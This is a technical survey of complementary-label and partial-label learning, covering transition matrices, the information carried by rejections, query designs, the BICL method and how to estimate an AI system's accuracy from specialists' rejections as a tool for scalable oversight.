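# Learning theory for supervision that only rules answers out

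## The setting: answers, rejections and candidate sets

A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but still be sure that it is not cardiovascular. Two branches of machine learning study how to use rejections like hers. In complementary-label learning, each training example is labelled with a class that it does not belong to. In partial-label learning, each example is labelled with a set of candidate classes, one of which is right. Both are parts of weakly supervised learning, the study of training on labels that are incomplete, vague or unreliable. Rejections first interested researchers because they are cheap to collect. A newer idea is to use them to supervise AI systems whose answers no single person can check.

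The cardiologist example comes from *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), by Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama. In AI safety, scalable oversight means methods of training and evaluating AI systems on tasks where human judgement is costly or hard to trust. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), Mallen and Belrose take their definition from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. They give the example of software security, where it would be extremely expensive to reliably check whether a complex program written by an AI system hides a subtle vulnerability.

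Specialisation is one reason a supervisor might be able to reject but not to answer. Confirming a diagnosis requires weighing it against every rival, most of which lie in other people's fields, while knowing one field well can be enough to reject it. Yin and colleagues argue that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, so supervisors who can only reject should become more common. Their other example is debugging, where an engineer can confirm that a fault does not originate in her component before anyone knows where it does. Rejecting can also be less work than choosing from a long list. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* that people do it all the time. For example, someone who hears a language they cannot identify may still say "not English".

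The specialist's "no" may still be wrong, because fields overlap and a disease can start in one organ and cause symptoms in another. Yin and colleagues acknowledge overlaps and uncertain experts as open problems. Their experiments derived the rejections from known answers instead of asking doctors, so they did not test whether specialists reject reliably, though that is plausible.

### Answers, loss and risk

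Suppose every question has the same K possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. In the medical case, K might be 4, with heart disease, cancer, infection and neurological disease as the answers. A classifier f takes an example x, here a patient's record, scores each answer and picks the one with the highest score. This is K-class classification, and a multiple-choice test for a language model has the same form.

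A loss L(f(x), y) is a number that measures how bad the classifier's output is when the correct answer is y. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk is the expected loss on new examples from the same source:

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)]

With the zero-one loss, the risk is the error rate, and the accuracy is one minus the risk. For training, practitioners usually replace the zero-one loss with a smoother one, because a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope for an optimisation procedure to follow. They can't compute the expected loss over all future examples, so they minimise the average loss over the examples they have.

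That average requires the correct answer y for every example. In standard supervised learning, the supervisor provides y as an ordinary label. A complementary label, or rejection, is one answer that the supervisor says is wrong. A partial label, or candidate set, is a set of answers that is supposed to contain the correct one, but the supervisor doesn't say which it is. For a patient with an infection, the ordinary label is "infection", a complementary label might be "not heart disease", and a candidate set might be "cancer or infection".

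Scoring even a single prediction is uncertain with a candidate set, because one can check only whether the prediction falls outside the set. *Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) defines a loss that counts an error only in that case. This loss can underestimate the true loss, since a prediction inside the set may still be wrong, but it cannot overestimate it.

### A rejection as a candidate set

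A single correct rejection is equivalent to a candidate set containing the other K−1 answers. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) noted this connection in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, describing a complementary label as an extreme case of a partial label. The rejection identifies the correct answer only when K is 2.

After m different correct rejections of the same example, K−m candidates remain, so K−1 rejections leave only the right answer. Repeating a rejection eliminates nothing new. If a supervisor picks a wrong answer at random each time without remembering earlier picks, it takes 5.5 rejections on average to eliminate all three wrong answers when K is 4, and about 25 to eliminate all nine when K is 10.

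How many answers a rejection removes also depends on how finely the task's designer has divided them. If the K answers are fields of medicine, "not cardiovascular" removes one. If they are individual diseases, it removes every cardiovascular disease on the list, and the example carries multiple complementary labels. The overview *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) treats the two cases as separate settings.

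One kind of question can produce both candidate sets and rejections. In *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the supervisor whether the correct answer is in a given group of m answers. A "yes" makes the group a candidate set, and a "no" rejects all m answers. They warn that keeping only the resulting sets discards information the learner needs, because the chance of receiving a particular set depends on how the questioner and the supervisor arrived at it.

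### Which wrong answer gets rejected

For single rejections, the entry T_jk of the transition matrix T is the probability that the supervisor rejects answer k when answer j is correct. Each row sums to 1. If the supervisor never rejects the correct answer, the diagonal entries are all zero.

The simplest case is the uniform assumption, under which every wrong answer is equally likely to be the rejected one, with probability 1/(K−1). For the four medical answers the matrix is:

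| Correct answer | Rejects heart disease | Rejects cancer | Rejects infection | Rejects neurological disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cancer | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Infection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Neurological disease | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

People who choose for themselves which wrong answer to rule out favor some over others. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an annotator looking at a picture of a meerkat is more likely to say "not a monkey" than "not a prairie dog" if she knows monkeys better. The choice also depends on the image, since someone looking at a handwritten 3 will more readily say that it is not a 1 than that it is not an 8. A biased matrix has unequal entries, so the heart disease row might read 0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1.

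Papers differ in how they orient the matrix. Here rows stand for correct answers and columns for rejected ones. Lin and Lin (2022), in *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates*, use this layout and call the matrix T, while Yu and colleagues use the same layout and call it Q. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, put the rejected class in the rows and the true class in the columns. Confusing the two layouts is harmless under the uniform assumption, because the matrix is symmetric, but it causes errors when the matrix is biased. For example, a reader who transposed the heart disease row above would mistake 0.6 for the chance of rejecting heart disease in a cancer patient.

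Using a single matrix also means assuming that the choice of which answer to reject depends only on the correct answer, not on the example. This is a simplification, because two patients with the same infection can look different, and a doctor may rule out cancer at a glance for one but hesitate over the other.

What the matrix provides is a link between the probabilities of rejections, which one can observe, and the probabilities of answers, which one wants. Write p_j for the probability that answer j is correct for a given example, and r_k for the probability that the supervisor rejects answer k. Then r_k is the sum of T_jk × p_j over all j. Under the uniform assumption this reduces to

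r_k = (1 − p_k)/(K − 1)

Suppose the probabilities of the four answers are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The supervisor then rejects the first answer with probability 0.1 and each of the others with probability 0.3. The most likely answer is rejected least often, which makes learning from rejections possible. Inverting the formula gives p_k = 1 − (K−1)r_k, which recovers 0.7 from 0.1. But this multiplies any error in the estimate of r_k by K−1, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.03 when K is 4 and 0.99 when K is 100.

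### How much one rejection is worth

Information theory also lets us compare a rejection with a correct answer in bits, where one bit settles a yes/no question whose two replies are equally likely. If all K answers are equally likely beforehand, learning the correct one yields log₂ K bits. After a uniform rejection, K−1 answers remain, all equally likely, so log₂(K−1) bits of uncertainty are left. The rejection therefore yields log₂ K − log₂(K−1) = log₂(K/(K−1)) bits.

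| K | Bits in an answer | Bits in one rejection | Answer ÷ rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.415 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.152 | 22 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.0145 | 458 |

For K = 4, three different rejections of one example determine its answer. This is consistent with the last column because each successive rejection gives more information. The first removes one of four answers and gives 0.415 bits, the second removes one of three and gives 0.585 bits, and the third removes one of two and gives 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits. A supervisor who gives only one rejection per example therefore provides just 0.415 bits per example.

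These figures describe a single example about which nothing is known, not the number of labels needed for training. A classifier learns from many similar examples together and may already have narrowed down the plausible answers. If two of the four answers remain equally plausible, a rejection chosen uniformly from the three wrong answers has a one-in-three chance of eliminating the wrong candidate and so identifying the correct answer. On average, the rejection provides a third of a bit of the one bit still missing.

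The uniform assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it leaves the learner with the most uncertainty that a correct rejection can leave, as Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*. They also measured the information in several sets of rejections for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in 10 classes. Simulated uniform rejections carried 0.153 bits each, close to the theoretical value, while rejections by human annotators carried only 0.081. Bias alone could not have pushed the human figure below the uniform one. It was lower because the annotators had rejected the correct class in 3.93% of cases.

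### From cheap labels to oversight

The candidate set is the older of the two ideas. Jin and Ghahramani (2002), in *Learning with Multiple Labels*, studied training data in which each example has several candidate labels and only one is correct. They placed the problem between ordinary labelling, where the set has one member, and having no label, where the set contains all K. In one of their motivating cases, two hired assessors give an example different labels, and the learner cannot tell which, if either, is right.

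Cour and colleagues found candidate sets in text written for other purposes. A photograph's caption lists the people in the picture without matching names to faces, and a screenplay lists the characters in a scene. Using sets from screenplays, their method named eight characters in 16 episodes of the TV series *Lost* with 6% error. They also gave what they believed to be the first theoretical conditions under which such learning must succeed. These conditions depend on the ambiguity degree, which is the largest probability that a particular wrong answer appears in the set with the right one. If two characters only ever appear together, the ambiguity degree is 1, and the learner cannot tell them apart however much data it has.

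Ishida and colleagues proposed complementary labels in 2017 to cut the cost of labelling. A crowdworker is slow to find the right class in a long list but can quickly say whether an image belongs to one randomly chosen class, and a "no" is a complementary label. Ishida and colleagues showed that under the uniform assumption such labels are enough to estimate a classifier's risk without bias. Yu and colleagues extended the approach to biased rejections later that year.

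For most of the following decade, the experiments stayed small. According to Mai and colleagues, earlier studies had used at most 20 classes, and the usual methods reached only 5 to 7% accuracy on a 100-class image collection, even with error-free simulated rejections. This low accuracy is not surprising, because ruling out one of 100 classes provides only 0.0145 bits of information.

Yin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) wanted rejections for a different reason. Ishida's crowdworkers could have given the right answer, only slowly, whereas the cardiologist cannot give it at all. Yin and colleagues use specialists' rejections to estimate how accurate an AI system is, then use the estimates to guide an automated search for better systems. They keep the fixed list of K answers, and they concede that a complementary label may not even be well defined for open-ended problems that are hard to convert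 to multiple choice.

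## Choosing the question to put to the supervisor

Once the list of K answers is fixed, someone still has to decide what to ask the supervisor about each example. Depending on the question, the same supervisor can produce uniform or heavily biased rejections on the same examples. A training method that suits one kind can fail completely on the other. Mai and colleagues trained several classifiers on one set of deliberately biased rejections for CIFAR-20, a set of photographs in 20 classes. A method that took the bias into account reached 50.8% accuracy, while SCARCE, a method designed for roughly uniform rejections, reached 5.0%, which is no better than guessing.

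### One answer at random

The simplest design, which Ishida and colleagues proposed for crowdworkers, is to draw one of the K answers at random and ask "Is it this one?" A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives a rejection.

The "no" replies satisfy the uniform assumption, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose answer j is correct. The questioner draws each answer with probability 1/K, and an accurate supervisor says "no" to all of them except j, so a "no" has probability (K−1)/K. For any wrong answer k,

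P(the question was about k | the reply was "no") = (1/K) ÷ ((K−1)/K) = 1/(K−1)

The supervisor's preferences do not affect the calculation, because the questioner chose which question to ask. The chance of a "no" is also the same for every example, whatever its correct answer. The rejected examples and the confirmed examples are therefore each a fair sample of all the examples.

With K possible answers, about one query in K returns a confirmation. With four answers, 1,000 queries yield about 250 confirmations and 750 rejections, and with 100 answers they yield about 10 and 990. The confirmations are worth keeping even when they are rare. If all 100 answers are equally likely beforehand, a query provides 0.081 bits on average, and confirmations account for about four-fifths of that. Ishida and colleagues keep both kinds of label and train on a weighted sum of the two risks.

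Yin and colleagues turn this design into a way of routing cases to specialists. Each of the K answers has its own specialist, and each case goes to a randomly chosen specialist, who says whether it belongs to her field. Choosing a specialist at random is the same as choosing an answer at random, so the same proof applies. For multiple-choice tests, where option B means something different in every question, they first shuffle the options and then treat the positions as the K answers.

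The proof depends on drawing the specialist without regard to the case. A hospital's triage desk violates this condition when it sends patients with chest pain to the cardiologist. Patients with chest infections would then receive the label "not heart disease" disproportionately often, and the infection row of T would no longer be uniform. Letting specialists skip cases they find hard causes a similar problem, because the remaining rejections come mostly from easy cases. Random routing deliberately sends most cases to the wrong specialist, which would be unacceptable in patient care but is feasible with stored records used to test an AI system.

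### Letting the supervisor choose

Supervisors have the easiest job when they may name any wrong answer, but the easiest rejections are often the least useful. In an example from Mai and colleagues, an annotator labeling a tomato may find it easier to say "not an animal" than to decide between fruit and vegetable, but this rejection leaves that decision open. Asking supervisors for harder rejections doesn't make their choice among the wrong answers uniform either. Yin and colleagues warn that asking for the "most plausible wrong option" would violate the assumption behind their estimates.

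Biased rejections can nevertheless carry more information than uniform ones. Suppose each patient has one of four equally common diseases (heart disease, cancer, infection or neurological disease), and a doctor says "not cancer" if the patient has heart disease and "not heart disease" otherwise. A learner that knows her habit can infer heart disease from "not cancer". Her rejections carry 0.81 bits on average, about twice the 0.415 bits of a uniform rejection. But the rows of T for the other three diseases are identical, so the learner cannot tell those diseases apart, however many of her rejections it sees.

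When the supervisor chooses freely, the learner therefore needs to know T, and T must be invertible, which means no two of its rows can be identical. The questioner cannot know a supervisor's habits in advance, so Yu and colleagues estimate T.

Reading a list of 100 classes for every image is tedious, so researchers show annotators a short list instead. Mai and colleagues compare two earlier collections in which the annotator saw four randomly drawn classes per image and picked one that did not fit. People annotated the first collection, and a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) annotated the second.

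Random menus reduce a supervisor's tendency to reject some classes more than others, but don't remove it. With ten classes, each class is on the menu 40% of the time, so it can't account for more than 40% of the rejections. On CIFAR-10, the model rejected its most frequently rejected class 3.3 times as often as its least frequently rejected one. For people the ratio was only 1.6, although they rejected the correct class more often than the model did.

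### Asking about a group of answers

Su and colleagues randomly draw m of the K possible answers and ask the supervisor whether the correct one is among them. The supervisor says "yes" for a share m/K of the examples. If all answers are equally likely, the reply provides the most information, one bit, when the group holds half of them. Asking about a single random answer provides 0.47 bits when K is 10 and 0.08 bits when K is 100.

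To recover the ordinary risk from these replies, Su and colleagues average the classifier's loss over the m answers in the group, as if each were correct in turn. They then prove that

R(f) = m × E[average loss | "yes"] − (m−1) × E[average loss | "no"]

After a "yes", the group contains the correct answer and m−1 random wrong ones, so m times its average loss is the loss on the correct answer plus m−1 typical losses on wrong answers. After a "no", the group contains only wrong answers, so its average loss estimates one typical loss. Subtracting this estimate m−1 times from the "yes" total leaves the loss on the correct answer.

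When m is 1, the second term vanishes, so the formula uses only the confirmations and wastes the rejections. The estimator that Ishida and colleagues derived for the same kind of data relies on the rejections instead. Both give unbiased estimates of the risk, so an estimator can be unbiased without making good use of the replies.

Larger groups also make this formula less stable, even when they make the replies more informative. The formula subtracts one estimated average from another, with weights that grow with m, so the result can fall below zero although the true risk cannot. For K = 10, Su and colleagues' upper bound on the estimation error is about 2.5 times as large at m = 7 as at m = 3. In one of their experiments, on photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 85.9% at m = 3 to 40.1% at m = 7. Replacing negative risk estimates with their absolute values during training raised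 accuracy to 91.3% at m = 3 and 88.6% at m = 7.

Reducing the replies to candidate sets did little harm in Su and colleagues' own tests, although they warn against it. They compared their direct method with PRODEN, an established partial-label method, which they trained on the converted replies. With the more stable of their loss functions, the direct method beat PRODEN by about two points on handwritten postal digits but lost by three to six points on clothing images. All the replies were simulated and free of errors.

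Another reason real supervisors would struggle with random groups is that they would have to know every class in a group before answering. Hu, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Active Learning with Partial Feedback*, imagine asking an annotator whether an image belongs to a category made up of 500 random classes. "Is this an animal?" also covers many classes, but people already know what an animal is.

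Hu and colleagues took their groups of classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and used the model's current predictions to choose each question. If the model is already nearly sure that a picture shows a dog, the next question can be about breeds. The expected information is greatest when the model gives the group a probability of one half. In simulations on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the rule that needed the fewest questions favoured those likely to eliminate many classes. It fully labelled 100,000 images with 484,000 yes/no questions, compared with 827,000 for fixed halving of the list.

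The resulting rejections are far from uniform because the questions are based on the model's guesses. This doesn't necessarily harm training. The questioner chooses the group without knowing the correct answer, so the reply adds only whether that answer is in the group. Hu and colleagues can therefore train the model to put its probability on the remaining classes without estimating T, although the formulas for uniform rejections no longer apply.

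### Fixing the menu in advance

Mai and colleagues (May 2026) chose to make the bias stronger. Their method, Bias-Induced Constrained Labeling (BICL), works as follows:

1. A neural network trained without labels converts each image into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the images into K clusters of similar ones.
2. For each cluster, the researchers draw four of the K classes at random. These four form the menu for every image in the cluster.
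3. A vision-language model sees each image with its menu, in shuffled order, and names one class that does not fit.
4. The researchers estimate T from five correctly labelled images per class.
5. They train a classifier on the rejections. Their main results use forward correction, a method that converts the classifier's predicted answers into predicted rejections using T.

Suppose the clusters matched 100 classes exactly. Each class would have its own four possible rejections, and any one rejection would be possible for only about five classes. A learner that knows T could then narrow 100 possibilities to about five on reading "not a bus", whereas 99 would remain if the rejected class were chosen uniformly from the wrong ones.

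There is still a gain with real clusters, which mix classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Mai and colleagues measured 2.07 bits per rejection with BICL and 0.18 bits with simulated uniform rejections. The theoretical value for uniform rejections is only 0.0145 bits. Most of the 0.18 is probably an overestimate that comes from estimating a 100-by-100 table of probabilities from a limited number of rejections.

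In the extreme case, each of four diseases has its own fixed rejection, and "not cancer" is used only for heart patients. A learner that knows the scheme can read "not cancer" as "heart disease", so each rejection is as informative as a full answer. But the extra information comes from the scheme, which nobody could set up without already knowing which patients have heart disease. In BICL, the clusters provide an approximation of this knowledge.

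### The lower bound

Mai and colleagues justify their design with a lower bound on the error rate. They start from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For any classifier that predicts the answer Y from the example X,

error rate ≥ (H(Y|X) − 1) / log₂(K−1)

Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains after seeing the example. It equals H(Y) − I(Y;X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty beforehand and I(Y;X) is the information that the example provides. Learning a rejection R cannot increase uncertainty on average, so H(Y) is at least as large as H(Y|R). Substituting the smaller quantity gives

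error rate ≥ (H(Y|R) − I(Y;X) − 1) / log₂(K−1)

The remaining uncertainty, H(Y|R), is largest when rejections are uniform. Concentrated rejections usually reduce it and so lower the bound, but not always. Mai and colleagues construct a 10-class matrix in which keeping only four possible rejections per class raises the uncertainty from 1.2 to 3.1 bits. In 10,000 simulated trials with random matrices, however, the same restriction lowered it every time.

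This bound does little to explain the method's success. It is a lower bound on the error rate, so reducing it does not reduce the error. The first inequality also holds whatever the rejections are, and it is at least as strict as the second. Both may be uninformative here. If CIFAR-100 images almost determine their classes, then I(Y;X) is close to 6.64 bits. Mai and colleagues measured an H(Y|R) of 6.46 bits for uniform rejections and 4.57 for BICL, so the bound would be negative in both cases. Counting how many classes share a rejection gives a better argument for the design, and the experiments give stronger support still.

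### What the experiments found

The table gives test accuracy on four image collections. The first three columns of results use forward correction. For the third, Mai and colleagues trained on the simulated uniform rejections and also directly on five correct labels per class. For the last column, the same vision-language model was asked to pick the correct class from the full list, and a classifier was trained on its answers in the standard way.

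| Collection | K | Uniform rejections | BICL | Uniform plus five correct labels per class | Model's direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 77.9% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-20 | 20 | 20.5% | 50.8% | 46.0% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5.5% | 46.7% | 44.5% | 36.5% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 200 | 4.0% | 32.2% | 27.2% | 16.5% |

BICL raised accuracy from 5.5% to 46.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.0% to 32.2% on TinyImageNet-200. Adding only 500 correct labels to the uniform rejections achieved nearly as much on CIFAR-100, with 44.5% accuracy. The remaining gap may partly reflect the choice of network. Mai and colleagues write that they used ResNet18 for this comparison, but the BICL figures in it match their results for the larger ResNet34. With ResNet18, BICL reached 44.8% on CIFAR-100, about the same as adding the labels, and kept a lead of about four points on TinyImageNet-200.

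The vision-language model's judgement seems to have contributed little to the gain. In a test on CIFAR-20, Mai and colleagues gave each true class a fixed menu of four labels that excluded the correct one, and replaced the model with a rule that rejected one of the four at random. Accuracy was 69.8% with the random rule and 68.9% with the model. They correctly conclude that the structure of T drives the improvement, but this also means that the useful information in this test came from the menus, not the labeller.

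The practical version probably works much the same way. A random menu of four out of 100 classes contains the correct class about 4% of the time, so a labeller choosing blindly would reject the correct class in about 1% of cases. The model did so in 0.026%, a real improvement on an already small error. The clusters matter much more. When Mai and colleagues changed only the network that produced the clusters on CIFAR-10, the information per rejection fell from 1.3 bits to about 0.4.

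### Rejecting compared with answering

The last column of the table is the most interesting for oversight. On the three collections with 20 or more classes, a classifier trained on the model's rejections was more accurate than one trained on the same model's answers. On TinyImageNet-200 it was nearly twice as accurate. Mai and colleagues infer that, with many classes, a vision-language model may be more reliable at ruling out wrong classes than at choosing the right one. If the same is true of other weak supervisors, people who cannot answer a hard question could provide useful training data by rejecting wrong answers. With only ten classes, the classifier trained on answers was more accurate, at 85.1% compared with 81.2%, so the advantage of rejections would depend on how hard the full question is.

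However, the methods were not compared under the same conditions. Only the rejection methods had the benefit of the clusters and of the correct labels used to estimate T (500 images on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on TinyImageNet-200). The model also chose from four classes when rejecting but from as many as 200 when answering. It often replied that the image was too blurry, until the researchers reworded the prompt to force a choice.

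A fairer test would give direct answers the same help as rejections. Researchers could use the correct labels to estimate how often the model confuses each class with each other class, then correct for those confusions when training on its direct answers. They could also use the clusters to shorten the list of possible answers. Until someone runs that comparison, the results support only the claim that short rejection questions, combined with clusters and a few correct labels, can beat uncorrected answers to long questions. They do not establish that rejecting answers is inherently the better use of a weak supervisor.

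### Which design to use

For measuring an AI system's accuracy, the best choice is a single random answer or a randomly chosen specialist. The questioner then controls which answers come up, so nobody has to estimate T. With fixed menus or free choice, any error in T would carry over into the accuracy estimate. Asking only about the system's own answer is a different design, better known as a way to train language models.

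Random single questions are also a reasonable start for training when K is small, but they become very inefficient as K grows. If the answers fall into groups that supervisors recognise, such as branches of medicine, each reply to a question about those groups will give more information, and letting the model choose the questions further reduces the number needed. This design suits anyone who wants a complete set of correct labels.

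BICL suits training with many possible answers, provided that similar examples cluster well and some correct labels are available. Those labels may provide most of the benefit, so it makes sense to try them first with ordinary training and with uniform rejections. Asking the supervisor about one random answer at a time can supply the labels, since each confirmation gives a correct one, but this is slow. Collecting an average of five labels per class takes about 80 queries when K is 4 and about 50,000 when K is 100. This method doesn't work if no specialist can ever confirm an answer.

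Letting the supervisor choose which answers to rule out makes most sense when the rejections already exist, as in medical notes where doctors have recorded what they ruled out. For new data, it is safer to let the questioner choose.

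## Measuring a model's accuracy without an answer key

Putting each question to one randomly chosen specialist leaves the questioner with many rejections and a few confirmed answers. Yin and colleagues use both to estimate how often an AI system is right on questions that have no answer key. Once the specialists have replied, the procedure works as follows:

1. Run the AI system on all the questions and record its choices.
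2. Among the questions with a rejection, count the clashes, meaning the cases where the system chose the very option that the specialist rejected.
3. Convert the share of clashes into an accuracy, and combine it with the system's accuracy on the confirmed answers.

### From clashes to accuracy

If specialists never reject the correct option, a right answer from the system cannot clash. A wrong answer clashes with probability 1/(K−1), because random questioning makes every wrong option equally likely to be the rejected one, and the system has chosen one of them. If A is the system's accuracy, the expected clash rate c is therefore

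c = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)c

On a four-option test, a wrong answer clashes with the ruled-out option about a third of the time, so the number of errors is roughly three times the number of clashes. This holds whatever pattern the errors follow, provided the questioner picked the options without looking at the system's answers. For example, if the system mistakes every cancer for an infection, those errors still clash about a third of the time.

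Yin and colleagues count the rejections that the system avoided instead of the clashes. If q is the share avoided, then c = 1 − q and the formula becomes

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

The observed share equals q on average, and the formula only multiplies this share by one constant and subtracts another, so the estimate of A is unbiased.

Reporting q as the accuracy would overstate A by (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1), because most wrong answers also avoid the rejected option. A system that guesses at random on a four-option test has an accuracy of 25% but avoids the rejected option on 75% of questions. With 16 options, a system that is always wrong still avoids it on 93% of questions.

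The formula is the zero-one-loss case of a result by Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018). *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* shows how to recover the expected value of any loss from uniform rejections. They proposed using this result to choose between trained models when the validation data contain no correct answers. They suggested, for example, a survey on very private questions, where software replaces each respondent's true answer with a random wrong one before saving it. The uniform assumption then holds by design, and no true answers remain to check a model against.

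### How precise the estimate is

Each rejection either produces a clash or doesn't, like the toss of a biased coin, so the observed clash rate over n independent rejections has variance c(1 − c)/n. Converting the rate to an accuracy multiplies this variance by (K−1)². Substituting c = (1 − A)/(K − 1) gives

variance = (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n

With n ordinary labels the variance would be A(1 − A)/n. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the number of rejections needed to match the precision of one ordinary label:

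1 + (K − 2)/A

Suppose a system answers 1,000 four-option questions, each with one wrong option ruled out, and picks the ruled-out option on 70 of them. Then c is 0.07, and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.07 = 0.79. The variance of this estimate is 2.79 × 0.21/1,000, so its standard error is 0.024, compared with 0.013 for 1,000 ordinary labels. About 3.5 rejections therefore give as much precision as one ordinary label.

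The exchange rate is much worse for long lists of options and for inaccurate systems:

| K | Accuracy 20% | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 80% | Accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 41 | 17 | 11 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 71 | 29 | 18.5 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 491 | 197 | 124 | 104 |

As accuracy approaches 100%, the rate falls towards K−1, which is also the number of different rejections needed to identify the answer to a single question. Systems that are often wrong take more supervision to measure. This is unfortunate for oversight, because a supervisor would most want a precise figure for tasks where the system may be failing.

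### Cheaper ways to use the specialists

The table assumes that each rejection concerns a different question, but collecting all K−1 rejections for the same question is more efficient. A wrong answer from the model then clashes with exactly one rejection and a right answer with none, so the K−1 rejections together are equivalent to one ordinary label, whatever the model's accuracy. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, matching one ordinary label takes 15 rejections instead of 71. However, this method requires showing each case to many specialists.

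If only one system needs testing, the questioner can use even fewer queries by looking at the system's answer and sending the case to the specialist responsible for that option. A reliable "yes" or "no" settles whether the system was right, so one query is as informative about its accuracy as one ordinary label. However, another system that gives a different answer needs a new query, and specialists who know what the AI system answered may defer to it. Rejections of randomly chosen options avoid both problems. Yin and colleagues could reuse theirs to score every candidate in an automated search for better systems.

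### The same correction in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have used this kind of correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs the test's sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and its specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative):

true share = (share testing positive + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

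*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to an HIV survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. With a test sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, the corrected prevalence estimate is 2.4%, because many of the positives were probably false.

A rejection is also an imperfect test of the system's answer. Right answers always pass, so the sensitivity is 1. Wrong answers fail only when they match the rejected answer, so the specificity is 1/(K−1). Putting these values into the formula gives (K−1)q − (K−2) again.

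The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J and measures the quality of the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate scales as 1/J². For rejections with K options, J is 1/(K−1), which is 0.33 with four options and 0.07 with 16. By comparison, a language model that correctly labels 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6.

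Those figures are for an example judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity requires a calibration set that people label by hand. In one of the paper's examples, narrowing the confidence interval to ten percentage points takes about 200 such labels, even with unlimited judged answers. Uniform rejections need no calibration set, since the random draw fixes J in advance.

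The random draw also makes comparisons between systems safer, because J is the same for every system when rejections are uniform. When supervisors choose what to reject, J depends on which wrong answers each system tends to give, so a comparison could go wrong as one did in Fiedler's test of two models on biology questions. The judges' J differed sharply between the two models, and applying one model's calibration to both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

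### Guarantees and error bars

Yin and colleagues also give bounds that hold at any sample size. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|estimated A − A| ≤ (K − 1) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

In the example with 1,000 rejections, setting δ to 0.05 gives a margin of 12.9 percentage points either way, compared with 4.7 points from the standard error. The bound is this loose because it allows for the worst possible clash rate, whereas an accurate system rarely clashes. An empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed clash rate, reduces the margin to 10.2 points. Yin and colleagues' theorem uses the smaller of the two bounds with the same δ. Strictly, each bound should get half of δ, because when the choice is made after seeing the data, the guarantee could fail if either bound fails.

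The standard error is more informative when there are many clashes but misleading when there are few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, are too narrow for small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, its interval has zero width.

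Rejections make this problem worse, because an imperfect system can avoid every rejected option. With ten options and an accuracy of 80%, the expected clash rate is only 2.2%. About one in ten tests with 100 rejections would produce no clashes, giving an estimated accuracy of 100% with a standard error of zero.

A Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives a sensible range in this case. The interval is calculated for the clash rate, and its endpoints are then converted into accuracies. For zero clashes in 100 rejections with ten options, the accuracy range is 67% to 100%.

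### Adding a few correct answers

Yin and colleagues combine the confirmed answers with the rejections by inverse-variance weighting, which gives the more precise estimate more weight. If V_o is the variance of the estimate from ordinary labels and V_c the variance of the estimate from rejections, the weight on the ordinary labels is

w = V_c/(V_o + V_c)

and the rejections get 1 − w. Suppose the supervisor in the four-option example also has 100 ordinary labels for other questions, and the system got 75 of them right. The two estimates are 0.75 and 0.79, with standard errors of 0.043 and 0.024. The weight on the ordinary labels comes to 0.24, and the combined estimate is 0.780 with a standard error of 0.021.

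The alternative is maximum likelihood, which finds the accuracy that makes all the observed counts most probable. Let S_o be the number of ordinary labels the system matched, S_c the number of rejections it avoided, and T the total number of mismatches and clashes. The estimate is the value of A that solves

S_o/A + S_c/(A + K − 2) = T/(1 − A)

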